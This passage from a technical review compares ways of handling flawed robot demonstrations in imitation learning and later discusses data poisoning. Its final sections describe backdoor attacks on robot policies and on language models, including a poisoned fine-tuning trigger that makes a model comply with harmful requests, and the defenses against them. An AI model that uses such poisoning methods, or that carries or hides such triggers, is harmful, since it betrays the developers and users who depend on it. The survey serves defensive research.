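| Fast | 66.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Slow | 38.1 | 51.5 | 71.9 |
| Fast and slow | 27.7 | 51.4 | 91.9 |
| Fast and failed | 57.0 | 78.3 | 84.1 |
| Slow and failed | 32.4 | 62.5 | 65.9 |

Penalizing had the highest average in all eight combinations, but four-fifths of its total lead over filtering came from three of them: the fast and slow mixture, the slow demonstrations alone, and the full set of 90. With fast demonstrations alone, the two methods were practically tied. On the full set, filtering reached 64.2% and penalizing 90.3%, although filtering had reached 87.8% on a set of 60 that also contained all three kinds of demonstration. Bu and colleagues attribute such reversals to a poorly chosen noise angle or confidence function.

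The penalized agent was also faster, taking 178 seconds in total for 100 attempts, compared with 255 for filtering with weights, 290 for filtering alone and 346 for no treatment. The operators had been told not to touch the table. The penalized agent touched it 8 times and the weighted agent 17 times. The learned rewards may explain these differences. With penalties, a demonstration's total reward had a correlation of −0.92 with its length, so long, clumsy attempts scored low. With weights, the correlation was 0.46, so long attempts tended to score higher than short ones. Steps with a weight of 0 are left out of training, so the weighted method doesn't learn how to score them.

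Bu and colleagues varied the noise angle from 10° to 180° on the full set of 90 demonstrations. Success rose with the angle, was highest between 20° and 60°, and then fell. The method lost useful steps and variety below that range and left too much noise above it.

A narrow angle especially hurt the penalizing version. At 10°, it treated some good steps as noise, and a penalty teaches the agent to avoid such steps, whereas a filter only discards them. IC-GAIL, which uses the same kind of penalty, also did worse than 2IWIL's weights in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the confidences were rough. Penalties seem to need more accurate scores than weights do.

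A second experiment used 60 fast and slow demonstrations of stacking one block on another. The angle applied only to the approach to the first block. Bu and colleagues gave the grasping and placing steps a confidence of 1.5, because they are few but decisive, and all other steps a confidence of 1.

| Success in block stacking | No treatment | Filtering | Filtering with weights | Penalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
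| Grasping the first block | 32.9% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 66.2% |
| Whole task | 1.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 7.5% |

The treatments at best doubled the grasping rate. They made the whole task only slightly easier, because the lifting, rotating and aligning after the grasp were not scored.

The score limits how far these results apply because it requires a known target and a task in which a straight path is right. If an obstacle were in the way, correct detours would look like noise. A program with this information could also steer the gripper to the target without demonstrations. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to use good scores than about how to obtain them.

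### When common mistakes outweigh rare good actions

Weighting reduces the influence of each bad example, but frequent bad examples can still outweigh good ones. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a state with two recorded actions. The better action has a confidence of 0.8 and the worse one 0.2, but the worse one occurs five times as often. Its total weight is therefore 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the better action, so the agent learns to prefer it.

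Whether this is an error depends on what the confidence means. By Wu and colleagues' definition, a confidence of 0.2 means that one in five examples of the action came from the optimal policy. In that case the optimal policy chooses the "worse" action more often, in a ratio of 1.0 to 0.8, so the weights are correct. But if the scores rate how good an action is, as a human rater's scores probably would, weighting trains the learner to prefer a worse action because it is common in the demonstrations.

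PN-GAIL counts each demonstrated pair partly as a good example and partly as a bad one. Its discriminator maximizes:

E_agent[log D(x)] + E_demo[r · log(1 − D(x))] + E_demo[(1 − r) · log D(x)]

The added last term pushes D up for low-confidence pairs, which lowers the agent's reward, −log D. The reward for a pair therefore cannot exceed −log(1 − r), which is 0.22 for a confidence of 0.2 and 1.61 for a confidence of 0.8. In 2IWIL, the reward for a pair has no upper limit and grows with how common the pair is in the data.

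These formulas imply that, at the optimum, the agent chooses the better of the two actions above 44% of the time with 2IWIL and 72% of the time with PN-GAIL. The higher rate is an improvement if the scores are quality ratings, but if they are probabilities in Wu and colleagues' sense, 44% is correct and PN-GAIL overcorrects.

Liu and colleagues tested PN-GAIL on six simulated control tasks, with confidence scores for 20% of the data, and it had the highest return in all six. In Walker2d, neither 2IWIL nor IC-GAIL did better than GAIL, which uses no confidence scores. In the pendulum task, where the agent must swing a rod upright, four-fifths of the demonstrations came from a mediocre policy, and the researchers calculated the scores from rewards. These are the conditions in which weighting should favor common mistakes. PN-GAIL reached an average return of −466, compared with −698 for CAIL,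 −117 for the optimal policy and −1,201 for random behavior.

Another test in the ant task used ten mediocre demonstrations for every optimal one. The other GAIL variants, including 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, performed about as well as GAIL without confidence scores, while PN-GAIL still learned from the few good examples. Its lead over CAIL, 2,960 to 2,337, was smaller than the spread between runs.

Part of PN-GAIL's advantage comes from better confidence scores rather than its penalty. Liu and colleagues also changed the classifier that extends the scores to unscored data, which cut its average error in the original ant task from 0.21 to 0.06. Versions with only one of the two changes performed worse than the full method. The demonstrations came from trained policies, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with the habits of human demonstrators.

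### What poor demonstrations add at low weight

*Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) compared weighting with discarding on an excavator that had to strip soil in three scoops. In simulation, a program supplied two demonstrations in each of ten rounds. One dug to about the correct depth of one meter, and the other dug less than half a meter. Its method weights each demonstration by task achievement, here the total amount of soil moved, which can be measured at the end of the task, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

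The method also adds random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands during recording. The demonstrator has to correct for them, so the recordings include recoveries. After each round, the program adjusts the size of the disturbances according to how far the learned policy deviates from the demonstrations. When Tahara and colleagues applied this to the mixed data with weights, the disturbances stayed stable. Without weights, they kept growing, because the program counted the gap between deep and shallow digging as policy error.

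With disturbances, the weighted version and a version that kept only the deep digs both reached the level of the good demonstrations, but the weighted version took fewer rounds. It also had twice as much data per round, so the result shows that the shallow digs were useful to learn from. A shallow dig still shows how to position the arm and move between scoops. The result doesn't show that weighting is better when good demonstrations are plentiful.

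Without the disturbances, behavior cloning on only the deep digs fell short of the best performance, and the weighted version often dug in the wrong place. In this task, the missing recoveries mattered at least as much as how the poor demonstrations were treated.

Two people then used a small real excavator to dig plastic beads, each deliberately giving five good and five poor demonstrations. The weighted method matched the good demonstrations and did significantly better than the unweighted methods, but the comparison on the real machine did not include discarding.

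### Thresholds on an action's advantage

If recordings include rewards, a program can estimate how good each action was, even inside a mediocre demonstration. Offline reinforcement learning trains a network called a critic to predict Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The *advantage* of a recorded action is how much better it is than what the current policy would do:

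A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) over actions a′ drawn from the policy

Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, compared two ways of using an action's advantage to weight it in behavior cloning. The binary rule is a filter that gives an action weight 1 if its advantage is above zero and weight 0 otherwise. The exponential rule gives it weight e^(A/β), where A is the advantage, up to a maximum of 20. With β = 1, advantages of 1, 0 and −1 receive weights of 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so this rule reduces the influence of bad actions without discarding them.

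The data came from reinforcement learning agents at various stages of training and included many failures. The table shows average returns on five of the tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Behavior cloning | Binary | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 386 | 860 | 664 |
| Standing on two legs | 386 | 881 | 797 |
| Humanoid running | 382 | 412 | 586 |
| Humanoid running down a corridor | 220 | 484 | 918 |
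| Humanoid jumping over gaps | 149 | 149 | 546 |

The binary rule did better on most of the easy tasks, the exponential rule did better on the humanoid tasks, and the two performed about equally on four robot-arm tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that an easy task needs only a few good examples, so removing mediocre actions does little harm. On humanoid running, the binary rule kept 10% to 12% of the actions, which was probably too few for such a complicated body. A stricter rule kept an action only if it beat the best of several alternatives. It retained 2% to 5% of the actions and scored 226, well below plain behavior cloning.

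Filtering by estimated advantage also avoids a weakness of filtering by results, which can keep poor actions that happened to turn out well. In an example adapted from Wang and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 0.9. Two-thirds of the recordings show the first action, so the average reward is about 0.63. Keeping only recordings with above-average rewards retains half of the first group and all of the second, which leaves equal numbers of each. A policy trained on them would choose the worse action half of the time. An accurate critic would value the actions at 0.5 and 0.9, so filtering by advantage would keep only recordings of the second.

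*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) notes that bias in the critic undermines advantage filtering, and that binary filters tend to approve too few actions early in training. Wang and colleagues instead found that, as training progressed, their critics increasingly overestimated inferior actions in the data, so the filter let more of them through.

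### A threshold that discards nothing

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses an advantage threshold to label actions instead of removing them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call the method RECAP. It works in rounds:

1. Run the robot, record whether each attempt succeeds, and let an operator take over at times to correct mistakes.
2. Train a value network on all the data to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long.
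3. Calculate each action's advantage from these predictions and compare it with a threshold for the task.
4. Train the policy on every action, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input.
5. When the robot works, always give the policy the positive label.

Suppose the value network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 40. The robot has made 60 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +10. If the second prediction had been 70, the advantage would have been −20. In pretraining, Amin and colleagues set each task's threshold at the 30th percentile of the value network's predictions.

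They object to exponential weights, much as others object to filters, because such weights discard or nearly discard much of the data. In their view, the result amounts to filtered imitation. But labeling is also close to filtering. With the positive label, the policy learns the distribution of the actions that passed the threshold. A filter with the same threshold would teach the same distribution, given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. The advantage of labeling must therefore come from what a real network learns from the rejected actions, such as how objects look and respond, and from states in which no action passed.

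RECAP automatically labels some data as positive, including every human correction, on the assumption that experts always correct well. Yet Amin and colleagues note that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. RECAP also labels all demonstrations for a new task as positive in the first round, so it does not protect a policy from poor demonstrations at that stage.

RECAP more than doubled successful tasks per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. These gains reflect the whole procedure, including the robot's practice and the operators' corrections, so they don't isolate the benefit of labeling data over discarding it. The company's later π0.7 experiment comes closer to isolating it because it compared models with and without quality labels. The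 survey *Physical AI* presents RECAP as an alternative to continuously updating a policy on the robot that lets engineers test each new version before the next round.

### Repairing the actions

Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, assumes that people usually mean to do something close to what they did. For each recorded action, it treats every action within a radius Δ as a possible intention. The weight R of each possibility is the policy's probability for it, scaled so that the weights within the radius add up to 1. Training therefore raises the probability of whichever nearby action is already most likely under the policy, until one action in each state has a high probability.

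Suppose a shaky operator records sideways speeds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 at three neighboring moments. A flexible network trained by behavior cloning may reproduce the wobble. With a radius of Δ = 0.4, a steady speed of 0.3 is within range of all three recordings, so the policy can use it throughout. However, so is any other steady speed from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss favors simple, consistent behavior but does not determine which consistent behavior is correct.

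The radius determines how far the method may depart from the demonstrated actions. At zero, Counter-BC is ordinary behavior cloning. If the radius covers every possible action, the policy can always take the same action, regardless of the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling actions to a maximum size of 1 and using a radius from 0.2 for skilled demonstrators to 0.5 for beginners. In their tests, too large a radius made the policy perform worse than behavior cloning.

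For the user study, 20 people used a joystick to make a real robot arm hit an air-hockey puck. Each practiced for a few minutes, then recorded two minutes of play, in which they sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-center. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained policies on random samples of 200 to 3,200 state-action pairs, equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play. They trained and tested each method 50 times.

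Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with behavior cloning, Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting, or a method that learns a weight for each state (p < 0.001 in every comparison). They also needed less time per hit than all three. Their arms traveled less distance per hit than with behavior cloning or Sasaki and Yamashina's method, but the distance did not differ significantly from that of the method with learned weights, whose robots stayed near their starting position and often missed.

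In simulation, when trained on demonstrations from operators of mixed skill, Counter-BC had a success rate at placing a can that was 21% higher than behavior cloning's in relative terms. Its advantage over Sasaki and Yamashina's method on the same task was 11%. Their method did better than Counter-BC in some tests with occasional random actions, because the most common action was then the correct one.

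The comparison with weighting was not entirely fair, because the third competitor is a simplified version of a method that uses information about who gave each demonstration, and here it ran without that information. Sagheb and Losey did not compare Counter-BC with a filter. Counter-BC took about five times as long to train as behavior cloning.

Small changes to the demonstrated actions can't fix a structural defect such as releasing the bowl too early. If opening the gripper is −1 and closing it is +1, the two commands are 2 apart, which is more than any recommended radius for the changes. A policy trained on early releases would still drop the bowl. Counter-BC also tends to learn only one way of doing a task when the demonstrations show several. That is harmless if either rim of the bowl will do, but not if the robot needs both options or if the demonstrators had different goals.

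### Conditions that favor each treatment

None of these experiments compared all four treatments on the same human data, so the choice has to rest on what each one requires.

| Treatment | Favorable conditions | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | The ranking is good, the scores are only roughly right, and enough good data remains | The policy loses rare situations |
| Weight | The scores are calibrated, and good data is scarce or the task is complex | Common mistakes keep their influence |
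| Penalize | The agent can practice safely, and the scores identify bad actions reliably | The agent learns to avoid good actions |
| Repair | The errors are small and scattered, and one way of doing the task is enough | The policy becomes too simple |
| Label as an input | The model is large, the data is varied, and someone has recorded successes or quality | Wrong labels pass as good examples |

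When the scores are doubtful, discarding or weighting demonstrations is safer than penalizing them, because with a wrong score the policy loses some useful data but isn't trained to avoid the behavior in it. The methods can also be combined. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, adding weights to the filter raised the average by 3.3 points, but on some datasets it gave worse results than filtering alone.

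## Can filtering protect against adversarial demonstrations?

Filtering can protect a policy from demonstrations that are wrong by accident, if the correct ones outnumber any group of wrong ones that agree with each other. It protects much less against demonstrations designed to mislead the learner. In recent experiments on real robot arms, three to five poisoned demonstrations were enough to teach a behavior that occurred only when a particular object or word appeared.

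In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues call a demonstration adversarial if it is structurally wrong, such as one that makes tea without water. They are concerned with honest mistakes, which they attribute to fatigue or a lack of knowledge about robotics. A filter that catches these mistakes may fail against sabotage because a saboteur, unlike a tired person, can try to get past it. A saboteur can also repeat the same error as often as needed, whereas different tired people tend to make different mistakes.

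### Keeping the most consistent demonstrations

Hussein and colleagues' method, R-MaxEnt, looks for the demonstrations that agree best with one another. It learns the weights and the policy together:

1. Describe each state-action pair by a set of features, such as "milk goes in after water".
2. Give each demonstration d a weight w_d between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations that the user assumes are trustworthy.
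3. For any given weights, consider the policies whose average features match those of the weighted demonstrations. Take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one.
4. Choose the weights that make the entropy of this policy as low as possible.

In symbols, the method solves:

min_w max_π −(1/M) Σ_d w_d Σ_s p(s | d) Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Here p(s | d) is how often demonstration d visits state s. Step 3 prevents the policy from being more certain than the data justify, and step 4 favors demonstrations that leave little doubt about what to do.

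Suppose that in one state, three demonstrations close the gripper and one opens it, and that M is 3. Keeping the three that close it gives a policy with an entropy of 0. Replacing one of them with the demonstration that opens it gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.64, so R-MaxEnt drops the demonstration that opens the gripper.

The weights tend toward 0 or 1 because the objective is linear in them. A standard duality argument turns the problem into minimizing this loss over the weights and the policy's parameters:

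−(1/M) Σ_d w_d c_d

The score c_d is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the actions in demonstration d. If four demonstrations have scores of −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.6, and M is 3, weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.30. Moving a weight of 0.1 from the third demonstration to the fourth raises the loss to 0.34, and moving more raises it further. For any fixed policy, the best choice is to give full weight to the M highest-scoring demonstrations and none to the rest, unless scores tie or M is not a whole number. R-MaxEnt is therefore a filter that keeps the top M demonstrations and updates the scores as the policy learns. Because the scores and the policy depend on each other, the search can stop at a suboptimal solution, though Hussein and colleagues report that it worked well in practice.

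### Tests with reversed actions and missing ingredients

Hussein and colleagues tested R-MaxEnt on two standard simulated tasks. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and in Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing upward. Each test used six demonstrations. They made the bad ones by changing an expert's actions. In Mountain-Car, for example, they replaced each action with the other of the two available.

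With four correct and two bad demonstrations, R-MaxEnt gave the correct ones a weight of 1 and the bad ones 0. Ordinary behavior cloning and three methods that could practice in the simulator got worse as the share of bad demonstrations rose. The three simulator methods did better than R-MaxEnt when all the demonstrations were correct, but they used 1.5 million simulated steps to do so. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hussein and colleagues found that every method learned a nearly random policy once most of the demonstrations were bad.

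For a more realistic test, three people made tea 12 times each, adding the ingredients in any order they liked. A vision network converted the recordings into sequences of seven possible actions, such as adding milk or stirring. The researchers then added bad demonstrations, each missing an ingredient. Without these, both R-MaxEnt and behavior cloning chose the right action every time. As the bad demonstrations increased, behavior cloning became less accurate, but R-MaxEnt's accuracy held steady until they outnumbered the correct ones. People also guided a robot's arms through each action, and the robot then made tea by following the learned policy.

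The tea test is the stronger evidence because people do leave out ingredients, and the mistake affects only part of the sequence. Demonstrations that reverse the action in every state contradict the correct ones as often as possible, so they are unusually easy to detect. Both tests involve choosing among a few named actions, and R-MaxEnt doesn't yet handle continuous commands such as the speed of a gripper.

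### What R-MaxEnt has to assume

R-MaxEnt takes M as known. In the simulated tests, it gave every correct demonstration a weight of 1 and every bad one a weight of 0, which is possible only if M equaled the true number of correct demonstrations. A user would normally have to guess that number.

Suppose there are four correct demonstrations and two bad ones, and each group is perfectly consistent. If the method keeps five demonstrations (M = 5), at least one of them is bad. If M is 4, it keeps exactly the correct ones, and if M is 3, it keeps three of them. But if M is 2, it may keep the two bad demonstrations, because they are as consistent with each other as any two correct ones. M must therefore be larger than the number of bad demonstrations that agree with each other, but no larger than the number of correct ones. With three of each, no value of M works. With two correct and four bad,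 setting M to 4 selects all the bad ones.

Bad demonstrations that disagree with each other are much less of a problem. In the earlier paper, Hussein and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid of 25 squares, using two correct demonstrations and three made up of random moves. R-MaxEnt gave no weight to the random ones, although they were in the majority. The resulting policy was 92% accurate, compared with 100% in a test with two correct demonstrations and no bad ones. The first policy may have been less accurate because its two correct demonstrations followed the same route, and so covered fewer squares than the two in the second test, which followed different routes.

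### Medians instead of averages

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also relies on most demonstrations being good, but its method does not need to identify the bad ones. It replaces the average in the behavior cloning loss with a *median of means*, which splits the data randomly into small batches, averages the loss within each batch, and takes the median of those averages.

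Suppose a policy has a loss of about 1 on each of 12 good state-action pairs and 21 on each of two corrupted ones. Split into seven batches of two, the pairs might give batch averages of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10.9 and 11.0. The mean of these is 3.9, while the median is 1.1. Raising the two corrupted losses to 1,000 would raise the mean to about 144 but leave the median at 1.1. However, four corrupted pairs in four different batches would raise the median too, even though ten of the 14 pairs would still be good. Smaller batches tolerate more corruption because each corrupted pair shares its batch with fewer good ones.

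The full method trains two policies, π and a rival π′:

1. Shuffle the state-action pairs and split them into batches of size b.
2. For each batch j, calculate ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′), the difference between the two policies' average losses.
3. Find the batch with the median difference.
4. On that batch, adjust π to reduce the difference and π′ to increase it.
5. Repeat with a new shuffle, and keep π at the end.

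If another policy fits the typical batch better than π does, π′ moves toward it and the difference grows. To keep the difference small, π has to fit the typical batch about as well as any other policy does.

Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy is close to the expert's policy π_E. With high probability,

E[TV(π, π_E)²] ≤ C · (log(|Π|/δ)/N + v)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. The average is over the states that the expert visits. N is the number of state-action pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ sets the permitted chance of failure, C is a constant, and v is the final value of the median difference. The guarantee requires a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. An adversary may alter pairs in any way, but the fraction altered,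 ε, must be less than half, and b must be at most 1/(3ε).

The limit on b ensures that at least two-thirds of the batches are clean, because each corrupted pair can spoil only one batch. A batch can hold at most six pairs at 5% corruption and only one at 20%. Above one-third corruption, even a batch of one is too large, so the guarantee as stated doesn't extend to one-half.

More data shrinks the first term in the bound but not the second. Liu and colleagues explain that v contains a part proportional to ε, plus any error from an imperfect search. The bound therefore permits serious mistakes if the corruption is concentrated in one place. Suppose a 200-step task ends with four steps that switch off a stove. If every demonstrator leaves the stove on, only 2% of the pairs are wrong, which is well within the permitted corruption. A policy that always leaves the stove on differs from the expert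 in only 2% of states, an error the bound allows.

Liu and colleagues did not test concentrated errors. They used four simulated walking and running robots, with 60,000 state-action pairs each, and replaced up to 20% of the actions, chosen at random, with either extreme or random commands. On the corrupted data, the median method performed nearly as well as behavior cloning did on clean data, while ordinary behavior cloning did far worse. With 15% corruption, increasing the data from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs did not bring ordinary behavior cloning up to the expert's level. The median method also outperformed Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting, but it took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as behavior cloning on clean data to reach 95% of the expert's performance.

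### Why agreement can't identify a good minority

Suppose 60 recordings show a bowl going onto a plate and 40 show it going onto a shelf. Two households could have these same recordings, with the plate correct in one and the shelf correct in the other. Any rule that uses only the recordings will keep the same group in both households and be wrong in one of them. Keeping the larger group relies on the assumption that most demonstrators are right, which cannot be tested from the recordings alone.

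The limit is not always one-half, because the errors may be spread over several wrong actions. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who acts correctly with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action from some noise distribution. If no single action receives more than a share ρ of the noise, the most common wrong action has a probability of at most ηρ. The correct action is sure to be the most common one if 1 − η > ηρ, which is the same as:

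η(1 + ρ) < 1

If all the noise falls on one wrong action, ρ is 1 and the error rate must be below 50%. If the noise is spread evenly over ten wrong actions, ρ is 0.1 and the error rate can be as high as 90%. This is why R-MaxEnt could pick out two correct demonstrations from among three random ones.

Learning also becomes harder as the error rate approaches the limit. Sriraman and colleagues show that when the noise is unknown and the learner can ask the expert about the states it reaches, the number of rounds needed grows as 1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))². If all the noise falls on one action, raising the error rate from 10% to 40% multiplies the number of rounds by 16.

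Learning from fixed recordings can be much harder still, even if the noise is known. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, because a noisy expert rarely gets far without a mistake and the recordings therefore contain few of the later states a perfect expert would reach. At an error rate of 10% per step, extending a task from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the number needed by about 190. Filtering whole demonstrations doesn't solve this, because only about one in 38,000 demonstrations of 100 steps would be free of errors.

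### Information that can break the tie

A filter needs information from outside the recordings to recognize a correct minority, such as a few trusted demonstrations. If 70 recordings show the shelf and 30 the plate, five trusted recordings of the plate are enough to show which group to keep. Lee and colleagues' similarity score uses trusted demonstrations in this way, so it doesn't require the good demonstrations to be in the majority.

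Knowing who recorded each demonstration can also help. If two people recorded all 70 shelf demonstrations and 15 people recorded the 30 plate demonstrations, counting people instead of recordings reverses the majority. Counting people also limits the influence of one contributor who submits the same error many times. It stops working if a saboteur can pose as many people, unless someone verifies contributors' identities or already knows which contributors are reliable.

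The third source is the outcome. Someone can train a policy on each group, run both, and see where the bowl ends up. Demo-SCORE and CUPID use such outcomes, so they can still work when most of the demonstrations are wrong. But whoever judges the rollouts has to know that the bowl belongs on the plate, and the rollouts have to include the situations in which the policy fails. A saboteur can design the demonstrations so that the policy fails only in situations the rollouts leave out.

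### Hidden triggers in robot data

Recent research on sabotage has focused on *backdoors*. A policy with a backdoor behaves normally until a cue, called the trigger, appears, and then does what the attacker intended. The attacker creates the backdoor by *data poisoning*, adding or altering training examples so that the policy learns to associate the trigger with the unwanted behavior.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the training set, for two industrial arms that sorted screws and packed items. When a trigger, an ordinary workshop object, appeared at the edge of the scene, the arm dropped an item during the lift. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, added three poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones for a low-cost arm that follows written instructions to place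 a toy brick. Their trigger was a made-up word in the instruction. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, added a small colored patch to some of the images in which the expert accelerated a simulated racing car, but left every action unchanged.

| Experiment | Poisoned share | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% of demonstrations | 8 to 10 successes in 10 | Attack worked 8 to 10 times in 10 |
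| Bühler and Schutera | 0.9% of demonstrations | About 50% success, as before poisoning | 0% success |
| Kalra and colleagues | 2.3% of state-action pairs | Reward of 839, compared with 841 before poisoning | Car accelerated in 96% of cases |

The policies were trained on unfiltered data, so these results don't measure how many poisoned demonstrations a filter would have caught. Some should have been easy to find by checking whether each demonstration succeeded. In Bühler and Schutera's poisoned demonstrations, the arm's target was a single fixed posture, and in those of Zhang and colleagues, the robot dropped an item. Kalra and colleagues' poisoned demonstrations are much harder to catch. Every action in them is the expert's own, so a score that judges only the actions gives the altered pairs the same confidence as the originals.

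The majority limit explains why so few examples are enough. Bühler and Schutera's three demonstrations made up less than 1% of the training set, but they were the only ones that contained the trigger word, so the contamination rate among demonstrations with that word was 100%. For a policy that can recognize the trigger, they don't conflict with the other demonstrations, and a filter that measures agreement may not detect a conflict either. Trusted demonstrations and test rollouts may also fail to reveal the attack if they don't contain the trigger.

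The low-cost arm's result probably overstates the effect of the poisoning somewhat, because even the unpoisoned policy succeeded only about 28% of the time when the instruction contained the made-up word, compared with about 50% without it. A single poisoned demonstration reduced that 28% to 7%, and three reduced it to zero. Each rate comes from 90 trials, but the trials covered only one robot, one task and one trigger word.

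The damage a backdoor does also depends on when someone activates it. When Kalra and colleagues triggered the car's backdoor up to 100 times per run at random moments, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795. The same number of activations at critical moments reduced the average to −4,732. A test that shows the trigger at random moments could therefore make a dangerous backdoor look almost harmless.

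### Defenses beyond the confidence score

A single confidence score is a weak defense against an attacker who knows how it works, and keeping it secret helps only until someone guesses it. An attacker would find it harder to pass several checks that use different information, such as the movement, the outcome, the camera images and the contributor's identity.

Bühler and Schutera argue that developers should treat a dataset's origin as a primary concern. Open-source robotics depends on shared recordings, and one community collection they describe contained about 22,900 demonstrations from 481 datasets. Records of origin allow a developer to exclude unknown contributors or remove everything from a contributor who turns out to be malicious, but they don't show that a demonstration is good.

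Other defenses are applied after training. Zhang and colleagues tried additional training on clean data, but the trigger still worked in three or four of five trials, and the robot never completed the task when the trigger was present. They had more success with a program that finds suspicious areas in the background of the camera image and covers them before the image reaches the policy. With this program, the robot completed the task in all five trials, although the researchers count one of them as a successful attack too. This defense relies on the trigger being in the background, so a trigger on the task objects or the robot could get past it.

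*TrustVLA* (2026) describes another defense that inspects images while the robot works. It requires a small set of clean recordings from the robot's surroundings but no knowledge of the trigger. It covers triggers confined to a small part of the image. Against attackers who adapt to it, the goal is to detect the problem and fail safely, with no guarantee that the robot can complete the task.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

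*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of an attack on a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so larger datasets did not offer protection. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

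This experiment tested pretraining, in which a model learns from general text rather than from demonstrations of a task. However, the researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Nobody has shown that the same is true of robot demonstrations, and Bühler and Schutera leave the question open.

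If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the dataset, a filter has to become more accurate as the dataset grows. Suppose that one document in 100,000 is poisoned and that an attack fails with 100 or fewer poisoned documents. In a collection of 100 million documents, 1,000 are poisoned, and the filter has to catch 90% of them. In a collection of a billion, it has to catch 99%. Adding clean data doesn't dilute the attack, though training only on clean data afterward can weaken it. In a separate test by Souly and colleagues, such training gradually reduced the effect of a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

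Anthropic cautions that gibberish is a low-stakes behavior and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. It also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. That advantage depends on the defender inspecting both and keeping enough information about where the data came from to act on any problems they find.

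## Why can a filter that finds bad demonstrations still give a bad policy?

Researchers often judge a confidence score by how well it separates bad demonstrations from good ones, but the quality of the trained policy also depends on how much harm the remaining bad demonstrations do and on what the policy could have learned from the discarded ones.

### Detection and success in one test

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi tested seven scores on a simplified simulated task in which an arm had to grasp an object and carry it to a goal. In each of two datasets, 40% of the demonstrations were bad. One dataset had subtle defects, such as tremor and detours. In the other, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object. Bedi measured each score's AUROC, then trained policies on the demonstrations that the score ranked highest. Every policy, including the unfiltered one,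 trained on 150 demonstrations. Each success rate is an average over three random seeds, with 50 rollouts per seed.

The isolation forest flags demonstrations with unusual actions. The nearest-neighbor score compares a demonstration with the most similar ones, and the alignment score compares it with the dataset average. Only these two scores use the states. The others use smoothness, length, the variation in the actions ("entropy"), or a combination of action features.

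| Score | AUROC, subtle defects | Success, subtle defects | AUROC, early release | Success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.968 | 71.3% | 0.543 | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.871 | Not reported | 0.863 | 48.0% |
| Length | 0.625 | 56.7% | 0.500 | 38.7% |
| Alignment | 0.528 | Not reported | 0.762 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.478 | 70.0% | 0.244 | 27.3% |
| Combination | 0.002 | 56.0% | 0.291 | 32.0% |
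| Entropy | 0.000 | 41.3% | 0.469 | 30.7% |
| No filter | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Oracle filter | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

For subtle defects, the isolation forest closed nearly all of the gap between no filter and the oracle filter. For early releases, it was little better than guessing and did not help. The nearest-neighbor score did best for early releases, closing 12 points of the 27-point gap, or about 45% (Bedi puts it at a third).

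Filtering by smoothness lowered success on early releases from 36.0% to 27.3%. An arm that drops its load can move as smoothly as one that holds on to it. The smoothness score had an AUROC of 0.244, so a bad demonstration outranked a good one about three times in four. Bedi treats the decrease in success as a trend, because differences between seeds could explain it.

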